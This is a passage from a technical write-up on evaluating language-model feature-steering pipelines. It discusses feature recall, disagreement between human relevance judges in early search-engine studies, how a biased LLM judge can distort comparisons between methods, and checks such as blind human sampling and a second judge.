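Low recall is sometimes harmless. If ten of the missed features are near-duplicates of one the pipeline chose, adding them would gain little. Grouping features with similar directions and counting each group once gives a fairer measure of recall. The method also misses features that help only in combination.

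### When judges disagree

All of these measures of behavior depend on someone deciding which replies pass. Early research on search engines had difficulty with a similar judgment. In a test reported in 1956, two groups searched the same 15,000 documents to answer 98 requests and then judged the results. They agreed on only 31% of the relevant documents, even after considering each other's choices, and the test went no further. Saracevic notes that later tests avoided the problem by using a single judge for each request.

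In the studies Saracevic reviewed, judgments by different groups usually overlapped by around 30%, though experts under laboratory conditions could reach 80%. Seven studies tested whether such disagreement changes which search method performs best, and found that it mostly doesn't when results are averaged over many requests. In one, three new judges ranked 19 ways of indexing almost exactly as the original judges had, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. In another, judgments overlapped by only about 30%, but the ranking of 33 search methods was stable apart from occasional swaps.

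There were exceptions. Results for individual requests often depended on the judge. The ranking also changed when only highly relevant documents counted. In a study with just seven requests, two methods with similar scores switched order when different judgments were used.

Averaging works because a judge's errors usually affect every method about equally. Suppose pipeline A truly satisfies the request in 60% of replies and pipeline B in 55%. A judge who gets 10% of the passes and 10% of the failures wrong would report 58% and 54%. The gap shrinks, but A still scores higher. Now suppose B steers more strongly, so its failures are full of the requested words, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of them. B's score rises to 63%, which makes it look better than A. Testing more requests wouldn't correct this error, because it favors B every time.

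Language-model judges are vulnerable to this second problem because one model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of replies. Overall agreement with people may not reveal it. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched people on 97.3% of predictions about whether a text would activate a feature, but the scores calculated from those predictions correlated at only 0.74 with the human scores. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), a cybersecurity study, two people rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5 and were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.41. The language-model judge's kappa against their consensus was 0.58.

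That judge was also 0.2 points harsher on average. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model likewise tended to rate features as less interpretable than a person did, although their scores for 56 features correlated at 0.85. Such harshness does little harm to a comparison if it applies equally to every condition.

Human raters should check a sample of replies from each condition without knowing which condition produced them, and the team should compare the judge's error rates across conditions. If the judge passes far more bad replies from one condition than from another, its ranking isn't reliable. The raters shouldn't see the feature labels either. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one expert read the models' labels before the texts and later reversed three judgments, which the researchers attribute to anchoring.

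A second judge from a different developer should then score everything again. If the ranking of the pipelines changes, the difference between them is too small or too dependent on the judge to support a conclusion. Results for a single request need even more caution. With 20 replies and a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points even if the judge makes no mistakes, so the team would need many more replies to be sure that the pipeline had handled "be more encouraging to beginners" better than another request.
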